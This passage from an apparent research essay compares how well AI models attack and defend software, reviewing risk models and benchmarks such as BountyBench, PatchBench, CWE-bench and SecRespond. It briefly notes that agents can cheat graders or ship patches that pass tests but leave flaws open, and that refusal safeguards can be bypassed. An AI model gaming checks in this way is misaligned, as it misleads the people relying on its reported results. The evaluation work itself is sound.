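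A hospital without security staff gains almost nothing directly from a model that finds flaws in source code, because it can't change the code of the programs it buys. It might gain a lot from a model that helps it install patches without interrupting care or decide which alarms to take seriously. The baseline for measuring uplift also includes the outside security company the hospital could hire, so AI gives uplift only where it does better than that company would for the same money, or where the hospital can't afford one.

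Volunteers maintain much of the free software that other programs depend on, and they lack time more than anything else. A volunteer who has five hours a week, and needs one hour to check a reported flaw and four to fix it, can just keep up with one genuine report a week. If other people then start using AI to search the code, ten reports might arrive each week, of which one is genuine. A volunteer who doesn't use AI fixes the flaw that week only if the first report they check is the genuine one, which happens 10% of the time. If AI cuts the repair to one hour, they can check up to four reports and still have time to fix the flaw, so the chance rises to 40%.

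AI gives the volunteer an uplift of 30 points, but the volunteer is still doing much worse than before the flood of reports. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that AI had made them less effective. Measuring a defender's uplift requires comparing defenders with and without AI under the same conditions, including the same attackers and workload. Whether defenders are better off than last year is a separate question, and it may matter more for the offence–defence balance.

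National health agencies are difficult to compare because a country usually has only one. Researchers can't assign AI to half of several hundred agencies, so they have to compare outbreaks handled with and without AI, which are also scarce. The five-country review mentioned earlier covered only 41 outbreaks, 54% of which met the seven-day detection target. To show that AI had raised that rate to 64%, a study would need roughly 375 outbreaks with AI and 375 without (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% statistical power). Researchers will often have to run old data through the new system instead, which can show whether it would have raised the alarm earlier but not whether officials would have acted on it.

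General claims about "defenders" hide these differences. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give cyber defenders a meaningful advantage. This is plausible for a large software firm with early access to the best models, but less so for the hospital, which has problems that the blueprint itself describes as decades old, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

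### A quantitative model of cyber risk

After choosing an actor and a baseline, evaluators still have to estimate how much harm the uplift would cause. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They object to capability thresholds because thresholds do not measure risk, so nobody can use them to tell how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether the reduction is enough.

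In simplified form, their model is the formula for expected yearly harm given earlier, with $P$ still the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm from each success. The number of attempts, though, is now the number of attackers, $M$, times the attempts each makes in a year, $a$:

$$E[H] = M \times a \times P \times h$$

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is an increase in $P$. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims. Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks that can be launched, which we can write as a ratio:

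$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{M_1 \times a_1}{M_0 \times a_0}$$

where 1 stands for a world with AI and 0 for one without. Suppose AI not only raises the success rate of the 10,000 novices from 2% to 10% but also draws in another 10,000, and everyone tries once. Volume doubles, the success rate rises fivefold, and the number of successes grows tenfold, from 200 to 2,000. A trial that gave AI to volunteers would detect only the fivefold part.

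The attackers in the scenarios differ in skill and resources, on an operational capacity (OC) scale from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of highly capable institutions. In one scenario, OC3 attackers use ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In another, OC4 attackers disrupt infrastructure.

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, based on threat intelligence and past cases, and one expert reviewed the estimate. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Each answer included an uncertainty range. The researchers combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from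 the ranges to get a distribution of total damage.

Human experts answered these questions for only one scenario, in a Delphi study where nine of them gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To produce estimates at scale, the researchers had language models play the experts, much as Landolt and colleagues did for their estimates of attack and defence steps. One human expert then checked whether the resulting uplift values were plausible.

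In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline. A hypothetical AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks raised it significantly further. Neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more, so the results support neither the common assumption that AI mainly helps novices nor the opposite view. No single factor dominated, but the four factors multiply, so expected damage grows about fivefold if AI raises each by half. Among the 14 tactics in the catalogue, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage, though the estimates varied a lot within each tactic.

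The reliability of these results depends mostly on the estimates used as inputs. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities of success, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The model's estimates are therefore least certain for quantities that trials can't measure and for the most capable AI systems. The simulated experts matched the humans fairly well on probabilities, but gave lower estimates of total risk and expressed less uncertainty. Human experts might therefore have produced higher, though not necessarily more accurate, figures for the other eight scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and provide them so that experts can see precisely where they disagree.

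The "best AI systems" in these results are those of 2025, so the estimates for an AI that solves both benchmarks may now be closer to the truth. The model also uses a fixed link between benchmark score and damage, so a given score implies the same risk however much defenders have improved. If a software firm used AI to remove half its flaws, the real $P$ would change, but the model's $P$ would stay the same unless experts estimated the probabilities again.

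## Tests that score attack and defence on the same systems

BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks in Murray and colleagues' model, tests defence as well as attack. It is a paired test, in which the same AI model attacks and repairs the same software with the same budget. If a model solves 80% of one set of attack problems and 50% of an unrelated set of repair problems, the second set may just contain harder software. Pairing rules out that explanation. It also gives results for each flaw, so it can show whether a model can exploit some flaws that it can't repair.

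### BountyBench

Many organisations pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their software. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485 and rebuilt the 25 software systems that contained them. AI agents got up to three attempts at each of three tasks per flaw:

- **Detect:** The agent gets the code but no description of the flaw. It has to find one and prove it with an exploit that works on the current version and fails on a patched one.
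- **Exploit:** The agent gets a description of a particular flaw, and has to write an exploit that passes a given check.
- **Patch:** The agent gets a description of the flaw, and has to change the code so that the researchers' own exploit fails and the software still passes its tests.

In one of the systems, users could delete other people's projects because the code never checked whether they were allowed to. Detect means finding the missing check, Exploit means deleting a project using an account that shouldn't be allowed to delete it, and Patch means adding the check.

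An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. Zhang and colleagues used two commercial harnesses, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and a simpler one of their own.

| Harness | Model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI | o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
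| Custom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom | o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

Three more custom agents scored 37.5–55% on Exploit and 45–50% on Patch. The commercial agents scored much higher on Patch than on Exploit, while the custom agents were roughly balanced. The commercial agents' defensive advantage seems to come largely from the harness, since o3's Patch score falls from 90% in a commercial harness to 35% in a custom one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial harnesses have good tools for editing code, which help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. Codex CLI also refused to cooperate 11–14% of the time, which may have lowered its attack scores. An attacker could build a better harness for exploits.

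The best agent at patching fixed flaws worth $14,422 in bounties, and the best at detection found flaws worth $3,720. The largest single bounty exceeds every agent's Patch total, so apparently none of them fixed that flaw, even those that fixed 90% of the others. Exploit has no dollar value because Zhang and colleagues found the harm from attacks harder to quantify, so the dollar figures can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

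### Newer models

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger paired test on 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program uses memory). Attackers and defenders received the same crash report. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the observable signs of the flaw, and a repair succeeded if the patched program compiled and those signs disappeared.

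| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired | Repair minus attack, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 (−18.0 to −5.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 (−38.0 to −6.8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 (−1.8 to +15.1) |

Two of the models clearly score higher on attack than on defence, and the result for the third is inconclusive. The gap also depends on the kind of flaw. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program kept using memory it had already released, but repaired only 11 of them.

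Models may have been trained on text about public flaws, so Heldt and colleagues also built five private test environments. Four contain flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, and the fifth is a specially constructed variant. Scores in these environments run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The average score across seven agents was higher for repair in two environments and higher for attack in the other three. In two of those three, every agent scored 0 for repair.

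Scores varied as much between models as between environments. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, repair scored 0.07 higher than attack over 15 matched pairs, but nine pairs were ties, and attack scored 0.17 higher when one environment was left out. On a further set of cryptographic tasks, repair scored higher in both environments. The researchers chose software they knew well, so we can't infer much about software in general from these averages.

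### Attack and defence at the same time

In both of these studies, attacker and defender mostly work alone. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tests them in direct competition, in the 23 contests mentioned earlier. The contests took place on Hack The Box, a platform for practising security skills. Two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.

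For the 46 teams, the table compares three increasingly strict definitions of a successful defence with initial access to the opponent's machine.

| What counts as a successful defence | Defence | Initial access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flaw patched | 54.3% | 28.3% | 0.0193 |
| The same, and the service stayed fully available | 23.9% | 28.3% | 0.81 |
| The same, and nobody broke in | 15.2% | 28.3% | 0.21 |

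Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost availability as a result. This is why the figures in the second row are so much lower than those in the first.

The data are too thin to support Balassone and colleagues' reading of the last two rows as near-parity. The 95% interval for the last comparison runs from a defensive lead of about 4 points to an offensive lead of about 30. The researchers also tightened the definition of success for defence but still counted initial access as a successful attack. Initial access is only the first stage of an attack, and only one of the 46 teams went on to gain full control of the opponent's machine. If a successful attack had required full control, defence would have been more common than attack even under its strictest definition, by 7 teams to 1.

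The setting favoured defence in some ways. Defenders started with full administrator access to their machine, while attackers had only a network address, and 15 minutes is short for an attack with several stages. People also stepped in to redirect agents that had got stuck. The study comes partly from Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the contests, and the study urges defenders to adopt that software.

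### Success at a given cost

An agent that succeeds often may still be too expensive to use. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compared models at a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The attack tasks were the 39 hacking puzzles in Cybench. For defence, the agents investigated two recorded intrusions at a fictional company, searching its logs to answer 31 questions worth 10,300 points. The test is only partly paired, because attack and defence use the same model, basic harness and budget but different systems.

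| Model | Attack puzzles solved | Cost per solved puzzle | Defence points earned | Cost per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | $1.31 | 83.7% | $3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | $1.43 | 92.1% | $3.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | 91.4% | $4.70 |
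| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | n/a | 88.4% | $3.52 |

The models ranked in nearly the opposite order on attack and defence. GPT-5.5 was the best attacker but one of the weaker defenders. Opus 4.8 was the best and cheapest defender, but as an attacker it cost the most per solved puzzle.

The two models at the bottom of the table scored poorly on attack because they refused most or all of the attempts. Fable 5 refused all 117 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's attack score rose to 87.2%, while its defence score fell to 78.8%, a drop that remains unexplained. A low attack score can therefore reflect a model's safeguards, which may not stop an attacker who bypasses them or obtains verified access.

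Whether a higher spending limit helped more with attack or defence depended on the model. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of the attack puzzles with a limit of $0.80 and 86% with $2.10, but doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score on the defence questions only from 73.0% to 73.9%. GPT-5.5 gained about 7 points in defence and under 3 in attack from the higher limits, partly because it had already solved most of the attack puzzles cheaply.

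Another problem is that the defence questions have been public since 2017. Given only the text of the questions, without the logs, Opus 4.8 earned half of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. Spending more can't improve an answer that a model already remembers, so the test may understate how much a larger budget helps defenders facing a new incident.

### What the patcher already knows

Patch scores depend heavily on whether the agent has to find the flaw first. In BountyBench it doesn't, so the 90% Patch score doesn't measure the ability to find flaws, which the low Detect scores suggest is the hardest part of the job.

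EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, tests agents on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The patching agent has to find the flaws itself. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), but fixed only 41.5% of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Most of the difficulty in patching was in finding the flaw. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) points to a hint experiment in which the older GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on patching once it was told which mechanism was broken.

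GPT-5.3-Codex is far better at attack than repair on EVMbench, but slightly better at repair in Heldt and colleagues' test, where the attack and repair tasks both start from a crash report. The two tests also use different software and scoring, so the crash report may not explain all of the reversal.

EVMbench also has weaknesses. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the dataset and reported that at least four supposedly serious flaws can't be exploited (OpenZeppelin, 2026). Models had probably also seen many of the audit reports in training.

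Both arrangements are reasonable. The BountyBench patcher is like a maintainer who receives a detailed report, and the EVMbench patcher is like one who wants to fix flaws before anyone reports them. Patching without a report may be getting easier. In *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), which tests only defence, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 67% of planted flaws on a single attempt without being told what or where they were.

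### Patches that pass the test and leave the flaw

Running an exploit shows whether it works, but a patch can stop one exploit and leave the flaw open to others. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 11 agents 213 flaws to repair in C and C++ programs, each with an input that crashed the program. After each repair, they tried many related inputs and checked that the program still handled ordinary inputs correctly.

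The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of cases but passed all the checks in only 59.2%. Across the agents, testing only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. Agents often added a safety check in the code where the program crashed but didn't fix the mistake that caused it. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was away from the point of the crash, so the inflation is probably smaller for typical flaws.

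Even slightly inflated repair scores could change the comparison with attack. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 175 of the 209 flaws in Heldt and colleagues' main test and exploited 161. If 15 of those repairs were faulty, attack would lead for all three models.

Heldt and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their private environments. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks, some of them on unfinished repairs. They also let an attacking agent read each patch and respond. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but it also won whenever the patch broke the program, so we can't tell how often it got around a working patch.

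Tests can also be too strict. While building CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had to rewrite some checks that rejected valid repairs for differing from the expected one.

### Comparing a patch score with an exploit score

Suppose that every check were perfect and both sides had the same information. A score of 90% on Patch and 32.5% on Exploit would still not show that a model is better at defence, because patches may simply be easier to write than exploits. A standard model of test results makes this explicit. It sets the log-odds of success equal to the model's ability $\theta$ minus the difficulty $b$ of the task:

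$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

The gap between the two scores, in log-odds, is then

$$(\theta_{\text{patch}} - \theta_{\text{exploit}}) + (b_{\text{exploit}} - b_{\text{patch}})$$

For o4-mini in Codex CLI, the gap is about 2.9. We can't tell from the test how much of this comes from the model's abilities and how much from the tasks. Human scores would help, because if security engineers also scored 90% and 32.5%, the model would have no particular strength in defence. Heldt and colleagues likewise warn that a difference between their task scores is not a calibrated measure of an advantage in capability.

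Comparing two models on the same tasks is one way around the problem, because the difficulty within each role then cancels out. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more of the 209 flaws than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, but repaired only 3 more. In log-odds, attack improved by about 2.0 and repair by about 0.1. This suggests offence gained more between those two models, whichever role is harder. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and one of them specialises in coding.

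Another option is to count the flaws that an attacker can exploit and a defender can't repair, which measures both roles in the same unit. GPT-5.5 failed to repair 31 flaws and failed to exploit only 8, so it could exploit but not repair at least 23. For Opus 4.7 the minimum is 47. For GPT-5.3-Codex the number could be between 0 and 34, so a model that repairs more flaws than it exploits may still exploit some that it can't repair.

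The same count works when the two sides use different models. If the attacker has GPT-5.5 and the defender has Opus 4.7, at least 81 of the 209 flaws are exposed. If they swap models, the minimum falls to zero.

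## Which security tasks have benchmarks and which do not

The paired tests cover finding a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it, but attackers and defenders have other tasks too. An attacker who gets into one machine usually has to move through the network to reach anything valuable. A defender has to install patches, notice intruders, work out what they did, remove them and get everything running again. The table shows roughly how well public benchmarks covered these tasks in late 2026.

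| Side | Task | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Finding flaws | Good |
| Attack | Reproducing known flaws | Good, but models have nearly solved the tests |
| Attack | Exploiting flaws | Good |
| Attack | Moving through a network | Some, rarely against live defenders |
| Defence | Auditing code | Thin until 2026, now good |
| Defence | Patching | Good |
| Defence | Installing patches | None in the surveys below |
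| Defence | Detecting intruders | Thin |
| Defence | Investigating | Some, mostly starting from alerts or set questions |
| Defence | Responding | Thin, and limited to written plans |
| Defence | Recovering | None in the surveys below |

### How the surveys counted

*LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists 11 benchmarks for AI agents that do security work. Seven test attack, two test defence and two test both. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues compiled the list by searching seven academic databases, mainly for work from 2022 to 2025, and favoured leading venues and influential preprints. The list is not exhaustive (it omits BountyBench, for example), so the ratio of seven to two is only a rough guide.

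Xu and colleagues' count is already out of date for code repair. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare CWE-bench with seven other repair benchmarks. Six of those date from 2026, and none is on Xu and colleagues' list. A count of benchmarks also does not reflect their size. Turing's *CyberStrike*, for example, counts as one benchmark but has 200 tasks, 120 of them in defensive engineering.

Benchmarks still poorly cover the work that follows a break-in. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten earlier security benchmarks and found only one that starts once an attacker is inside. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) states that existing defensive benchmarks each cover a single task, such as picking out the technical signs of an attack from a threat report. It proposes a benchmark of five linked tasks,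 in which the agent has to work out for itself how the findings from one task affect the others. This would be closer to a real incident, where a mistake during detection can spoil the response.

None of these lists includes a test of installing patches across an organisation's machines, although installation takes defenders much of their time.

Some attack tasks also lack benchmarks. Zhuo and colleagues found no benchmark for combining several exploits into one attack, or for controlling machines after breaking into them. Xu and colleagues found little research on whether attacking agents can avoid defenders who respond in real time. The most complete attack tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

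### Attack tests that models have nearly solved

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. The agent gets a whole project, is not told which functions are vulnerable, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws, according to *When AI Agents Learn to Hunt* (2026), an article about it.

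In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported a best score of 28.9%. By June, LLM Stats' *CyberGym leaderboard* (2026) listed self-reported scores of 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model. The top two models differ by about 20 flaws out of 1,507, which could easily be due to chance or a difference in harness.

Cybench scores have also risen. The best score in Xu and colleagues' list is GPT-4o's 22.5%, while GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the Cybench puzzles in Kassianik and colleagues' cost comparison.

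CyberGym is nearly solved, so the next model can gain at most 17 points on it, however much better it is at reproducing flaws. Defensive tests with lower scores have more room to rise, so a comparison of recent gains could make defence appear to be catching up only because attack scores can't rise much further. Researchers have responded with harder attack tests. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite one that requires an agent to turn a flaw into an attack with real consequences, and another that grades the steps in between.

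### Why defence is harder to grade

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance to attacks being easy to check. If an exploit works, the attack has succeeded, but a patch that blocks that exploit may not stop others. The patch may also block too much, for instance by preventing all downloads from a file server that leaked a few private files. Chismon thinks defensive work is hard to automate because it lacks a clear signal of success, and the same lack makes it hard to test.

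Graders work around this problem in several ways, each with its own errors. Many compare a patch with the developer's fix and tests. But published fixes may be in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

Another way to grade a repair is to run exploits and functionality checks that the agent hasn't seen. Partial repairs can pass if there are too few of these tests, which is the error PatchBench measured, and good repairs can fail if the tests are too rigid. Agents can also cheat by looking up a published fix or exploiting weaknesses in the grading software.

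Questions with fixed answers are much easier to grade. Meta's CyberSOCEval uses multiple-choice questions to test how well models analyze malware and read threat reports, according to SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*. But *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a review of incident response benchmarks, points out that such knowledge tests don't specifically measure the ability to handle an attack. A question also shows the model what to look for. A model asked "Which account did the intruder use?" learns that there was an intruder who used an account.

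For open-ended work such as an incident report, experts can write a checklist of what a good report should contain. But a report then gets no credit for finding a real trace of the attack that the experts overlooked, and several trivial items can outweigh a vital one. Another language model often judges whether the report satisfies each item, and different model judges can make the same mistakes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite a study of security patches in which the judges' verdicts matched one another but not the results of running the code.

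Some defensive tasks do allow a direct check. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues) has agents read threat reports and write rules for detecting the attacks described there, then evaluates the rules on emulated attacks with known correct answers. However, a rule that catches the emulated attack may miss a variant.

### Auditing and repairing code

CWE-bench, published in November 2026, tests whether an agent can make a program safe without being told what is wrong with it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inserted new flaws into real open-source projects to make 250 tasks in eight programming languages. The flaws cover 185 types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and the threats it faces, but not the type, location or number of the flaws. It has an hour to find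 and repair them, without internet access.

The score for an attempt is

$$R = S \times F$$

where $S$ is 1 if the patch blocks all the researchers' exploits and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 if the program still passes its functionality tests. A patch that secures the program by breaking it therefore scores 0. To find errors in these checks, the researchers had panels of AI judges inspect repaired programs, and reviewed disagreements between the judges and the checks by hand. The judges had no part in the final scores.

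| Model | Success on one attempt | At least one success in four | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

Six other models scored between 42% and 55% on one attempt. Each successful repair cost about 7 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about $2.76 with Opus 5.5, so even a volunteer maintainer could afford to run the cheaper model regularly. The researchers published 100 tasks and kept 150 private. Models scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that memorised answers contributed little to the scores.

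The column for four attempts is less useful to defenders than it looks, because a maintainer with four different patches doesn't have the researchers' hidden exploits to test them with and may not know which one to install. Consistency may matter more. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts for 138 tasks (55%), and Opus 5.5 did so for 132.

Every project in CWE-bench contains a flaw, so it can't measure how often an agent would report or try to fix a nonexistent flaw in sound code. The flaws are also artificial, and may be easier or harder to notice than those programmers introduce by accident. The benchmark is broad, but it includes only 183 of the 956 active weaknesses in the catalogue. Some of the rest, such as confusing code, can't be tested with an exploit.

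### Investigating after a break-in

SecRespond tests how well an agent can investigate a machine that an attacker has already taken over, a stage that CWE-bench does not reach. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba, attacked ten cloud machines and saved a copy of each disk. The agent gets the copy along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and has to reconstruct the attack and write a cleanup plan. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions triggered alerts, so the agent has to find the traces of the rest on the disk by itself.

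Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, a report can earn three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying the cause) and two for planning (one if the fix is correct and one if it is complete). Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 23 models, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning.

Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap, scoring 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on planning. Agents usually recommended a sensible first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but often failed to recommend replacing stolen passwords or checking that the service still worked afterwards.

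Unlike many security benchmarks, SecRespond also includes a baseline, a conventional scanner. The scanner detected 43.6% of the malicious files, processes and network connections, while the models averaged 75.4%. It detected 2.1% of the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access after a restart or clean-up, compared with 58.8% for the models. The models did much better than this one tool, but the study doesn't compare them with the human investigators who normally do this work.

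Opus 4.7's lead depends on how refusals are scored. It refused to work on one of the ten machines, and Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero, as CWE-bench would, would lower its scores to about 71% and 59% and put other models ahead on both measures. A defender whose model refused to help during an incident would probably consider that a failure.

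Another weakness is that the judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, graded all the reports, including their own. Self-grading doesn't seem to have produced consistently strong favouritism, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of 23 models in planning, but it could still have affected close comparisons.

SecRespond ends with a written plan. It does not require agents to clean an infected machine, restore data from a backup or decide whether a hospital can safely reconnect its systems.

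### Hunting for intruders without an alert

In threat hunting, investigators search records of ordinary activity for possible intruders without an alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests this with 106 recorded attack procedures. In each run, the agent can search a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log entries and must identify the exact times of the malicious events.

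None of the five models in the paper passed. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for each of 13 attack tactics, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did this for five tactics, and the other four models did it for none. On average, Opus 4.6 correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events.

Simbian (2026), the security company that released the benchmark, reports that Opus 4.6 was the best of 11 models and detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports both a coverage score of 0.46 and a much lower share of all malicious events found, 4.49%.

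The two figures can both be right if one is an average across tactics and the other a share of all events. Suppose one tactic leaves 10 malicious events and another leaves 1,000, and the agent finds all of the 10 and none of the 1,000. Its average per tactic is 50%, but it has found only about 1% of the events. The average is better for judging whether a defender would notice each part of an attack, while the share of events matters more for reconstructing everything the intruder did. Finding one event may be enough to raise the alarm, so 3.8% probably understates how well the models detect attacks.

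The labels add to the uncertainty. They come from Sigma rules, a public format for describing suspicious log entries, so an event counts as malicious only if a rule matches it.

Agents were also limited to 50 searches per run, and some treated the task as finished and stopped early. Simbian blames the lack of a good harness, which would supply background information and keep the agent investigating. Simbian sells security agents, so it benefits from the conclusion that a model alone isn't enough, but that conclusion has some support elsewhere. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), which covers 30 hunting tasks, found that models did better when guided through a fixed sequence of steps than when left to reason freely.

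The published scores stop at Opus 4.6, so they reflect AI capabilities in early 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since and might score very differently on the same test.

### What the missing tests hide

Models scored much higher on tests that gave them alerts or questions to start from than on the hunting test. In an earlier Simbian test that started from alerts, models completed 61–67% of the tasks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*. In Kassianik and colleagues' test, where set questions guided the investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agents also received background from earlier parts of the case. The three tests differ in models, data and scoring, so we can't attribute the whole difference to guidance. Still, defenders who already have alerts and a clear question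 may get a lot of help from models that can't hunt on their own.

Relying on attack scores also hides defensive skill. Opus 4.8, for example, was only a middling attacker in Kassianik and colleagues' comparison. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues found no code-auditing benchmark that tested whether models could detect flaws across a whole project. By November, results on CWE-bench showed that models could often detect and repair such flaws. Models may have had some of that skill before there was a test for it.

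Gaps in benchmark coverage can also hide models' weaknesses. Several repair benchmarks cover only memory errors in C and C++, because software can detect these automatically. On CWE-bench, Opus 5.5 repaired 75.0% of the flaws in C and C++ but only 62.5% of those in Java. Across all languages, even the best models repaired less than 60% of flaws in login systems. A test that covers only memory errors could therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be on a typical company's software.

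False alarms are another gap in the benchmarks. Every machine in SecRespond has been hacked and every project in CWE-bench has a flaw, so neither tests how often a model raises an alarm about a clean one. In real monitoring, almost every event is harmless. If 1 event in 1,000 is malicious, and a model flags 90% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones, only about 8% of its alarms are real. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) presents a benchmark that includes harmless samples partly for this reason.

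Missing tests of offensive skills may make AI look more dangerous than it is. A model that reproduces 83% of known flaws might still fail at combining exploits or avoiding an alert defender, or it might be very good at both, because the score does not measure either skill.

When an attack or defence takes several steps, one untested step can leave the overall result almost unknown. Suppose agents find and repair 67% of the serious flaws in an organisation's software, but we know only that the organisation installs each patch on between 20% and 90% of its machines within a month. It has then removed between 13% and 60% of the danger, if we count each flaw on each machine equally. We could narrow that range only by measuring installation, not by improving the repair score.

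## How fast offensive skill has grown, and the missing defensive curve

To forecast when attackers or defenders will cross a threshold, researchers need a measure they can track over several years. Benchmark percentages are poor for this because they stop at 100. For attack skills, several groups use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

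### How to estimate a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and others have since applied it to cyberattacks. The steps are:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths and time human experts on them.
2. Run a model on every task, preferably several times, with a fixed limit on computing.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
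4. Read off the task length at which the curve passes 50% or 80%. This is the model's time horizon.
5. Repeat this for each new leading model, plot the horizons against release dates, and fit an exponential trend to get a doubling time.

The usual curve is the same model of test results that separated ability from difficulty in the comparison of patch and exploit scores, except that human time now stands in for difficulty. If $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

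$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Suppose $h$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 0.7. The model then succeeds at about 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so one group's 80% figure isn't comparable with another's 50% figure.

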